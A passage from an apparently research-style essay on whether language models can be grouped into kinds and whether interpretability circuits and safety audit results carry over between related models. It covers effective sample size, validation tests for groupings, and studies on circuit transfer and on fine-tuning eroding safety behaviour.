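The easiest remedy is to keep one model per lineage. Linguists have long used similar balanced samples, but *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) points out that these samples discard most of the data without achieving complete independence.

Models from separate lineages aren't fully independent either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that share a developer or a base architecture. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no detectable difference between same-family pairs and other pairs on numerical estimation problems. Some of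 the agreement may come from questions that mislead every model.

For n observations with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent observations is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation (ρ) of about 0.52 between the answers of five language models, so the five count as about 1.6 independent models. By the same formula, 20 fine-tuned copies with a correlation of 0.9 would count as about 1.1. Correlations between answers may differ from correlations between internal structures, so researchers would need to estimate ρ for the property they are studying.

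As a fallback, Felsenstein suggests comparing two close relatives in each of many separate pairs and counting how often the difference goes in the same direction. With one pair of fine-tuned copies per base model, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.06 for five base models and about 0.03 for six.

The cleanest way to get independent samples is to train new networks from scratch, using the same training recipe with different random seeds. Conclusions from these networks apply only to that recipe. Few laboratories can afford to do this for large models.

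### A sequence of tests

A grouping that somebody proposes as a kind should go through six tests, roughly from the narrowest claim to the most demanding.

| Test | What researchers do | What failure means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New seeds | Fix the rule for assigning groups, then train and sort a new batch | The groups describe particular training runs |
| New inputs | Repeat the measurements on other inputs within the range the claim covers | The groups depend on the original inputs, and the claim needs narrowing |
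| Another measure | Use a second measure that should detect the same differences | The groups may be a product of the first measure |
| Null model | Run the whole procedure on data or networks without groups | The procedure can produce such groups by itself |
| Crossed design | Train every combination of several architectures, objectives and datasets | If the groups match one factor, they only restate it |
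| Prediction | Predict a property that played no part in the clustering, and compare with predictions from lineage and architecture | The groups may be stable, but knowing a network's group adds nothing |

An arbitrary grouping can easily pass the test with new seeds. Suppose networks are evenly spread between 0 and 1 on some measurement, and researchers divide them at 0.5. In every new batch, the two halves will average about 0.25 and 0.75. Gao and colleagues found the same problem when they clustered half of their data and assigned the other half to the clusters. So the new batch has to show a real gap near the boundary, or the groups have to differ in something other than the measurement that defines them.

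When a grouping fails on new inputs, the task used to define it may have been too broad. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits in several versions of the same task, such as sentences with different wording. In 86 of 136 pairs of versions, the circuit found for one version worked on the other, but not vice versa. A group of networks that "use the same circuit" for such a task may therefore split, or merge with another group, when the wording changes.

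The result can also depend on the size of the components being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and whole layer blocks with circuits made of individual neurons. The larger components gave consistent circuits, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent.

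A null model has to match the claim being tested. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found that removing five attention heads from the language model OLMo 1B lowered its accuracy at continuing ordered sequences, such as days of the week, by 81 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so the 81-point drop alone is not strong evidence that the five heads carry out the task.

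Even a comparison with random components can mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital.

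Even a small crossed design, with two architectures, two objectives and two datasets, needs 32 training runs to include four seeds per combination. Researchers can then compare networks that differ in only one factor and check whether its effect depends on the other two. If groups appear among networks with the same architecture, objective and data, as the two kinds of sorting network did, differences in those factors cannot explain them.

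A crossed design can also show that a grouping has several parts. *What, Where, and How* (2026) applied one method to four combinations of code model and programming language. The ranking of circuit overlap across languages was the same in different models, but the amount of overlap differed.

The prediction test should hold out whole lineages, as PhyloLM's benchmark test did. If it holds out single models, their siblings remain in the data used to fit the prediction, and lineage alone could produce a good score. The BERT clusters separated by loss barriers passed a version of this test within one lineage, but the test used the same models from which the clusters were formed.

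### Carrying a finding from one model to another

One practical reason to sort models into kinds is to avoid studying each model separately. If researchers find a circuit in one member of a kind, they should be able to expect it in the others. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for such inferences, partly because nobody has established what would make a sample of language models representative.

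It is also unclear what counts as the same circuit. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model track noun phrases. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this in a copy trained from another seed.

Trott proposes five ways circuits might correspond. They might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar layers, connect to other components in the same way, or lie in similar regions of weight space. He considers only the first strictly necessary.

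He tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes. The growth of this attention over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

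The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that rise once at around the same time will correlate strongly. With this study's 16 checkpoints, two curves that jump from 0 to 1 at neighboring checkpoints in the middle would correlate at 0.88. Trott also measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a similar pattern for ambiguous words. The ability to interpret them developed similarly across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, but the layer with the most important heads varied.

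Results are less encouraging across training recipes. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that activates only some of its components for each token, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Removing attention heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points but didn't harm the other two models. OLMo relied most on heads that attend to the repeated name, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the correct one. Among the 12 combinations of four tasks and three models, no two had the same main type of head with a comparable effect. Xu concludes that the search procedure carries over to other models but the specific circuit doesn't.

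Xu used only one copy of each model, so some of the differences could come from the random seed. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small fails the name task, preferring the right name only 57% of the time, whereas He and colleagues found it at least 98.9% accurate on such sentences. The studies' prompts or scoring may differ in ways that also affect the circuits.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits overlap more between models of the same family than between models of different families. For factual questions, circuits in two sizes of Llama shared 74% of their connections, compared with 49% to 61% for models from different families. For modular arithmetic, the two Llama models shared 82%, compared with 68% to 73% across families. The within-family figures come from only one pair of models, and overlap doesn't show that a circuit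 does the same job in both. Some of the overlap may also be generic, since Li and Subramani found that even circuits for unrelated tasks share most of their larger components.

Interventions provide more direct evidence. Yavuz asked models from three families questions that take two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz then copied the activations of 12 chosen neurons from the first-step question into the two-step question. In 26 of 32 tests, this made the models begin their response with the intermediate answer, such as Simba. The same kind of intervention worked in all three families, but Yavuz had to choose new neurons for each model and question. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that produced this effect had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

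All 12 neurons together reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. If one model has several interchangeable sets of neurons, failing to find a match for one set in another model is weak evidence that the two models work differently.

Steering vectors, directions that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change behavior, sometimes transfer too. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used a linear map to transfer steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models to a larger one, where most had similar effects. Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen, so the transfer between Llama models doesn't show that family is the right boundary.

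### Whether an audit of one model covers another

Safety results are a harder case, because even closely related models can differ. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Their safety scores also varied a surprising amount with trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. *SafeGene* (2026) found in five model families that fine-tuning for an ordinary task often made harmful requests more likely to succeed. Many models could be affected, since *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 published derivatives of four small base models.

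Regulators already allow some transfer of this kind. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to have outside experts evaluate a model for systemic risk, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find an evaluator (summarized by Future of Life Institute, 2025). According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the comparison uses benchmark performance and characteristics such as architecture. If the benchmarks measured only ability, a fine-tuned model could meet both criteria after losing its parent's safety behavior.

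A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many audits a group would need. Suppose auditors choose n members of a group independently and find the same property in all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of members that lack the property is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After one audit this limit is 95%, so one audit establishes almost nothing about the group. After 20 audits the limit is about 14%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. Auditing 59 fine-tuned copies of one base model would not be enough for a group that includes many base models, because the copies are not independent samples of that group.
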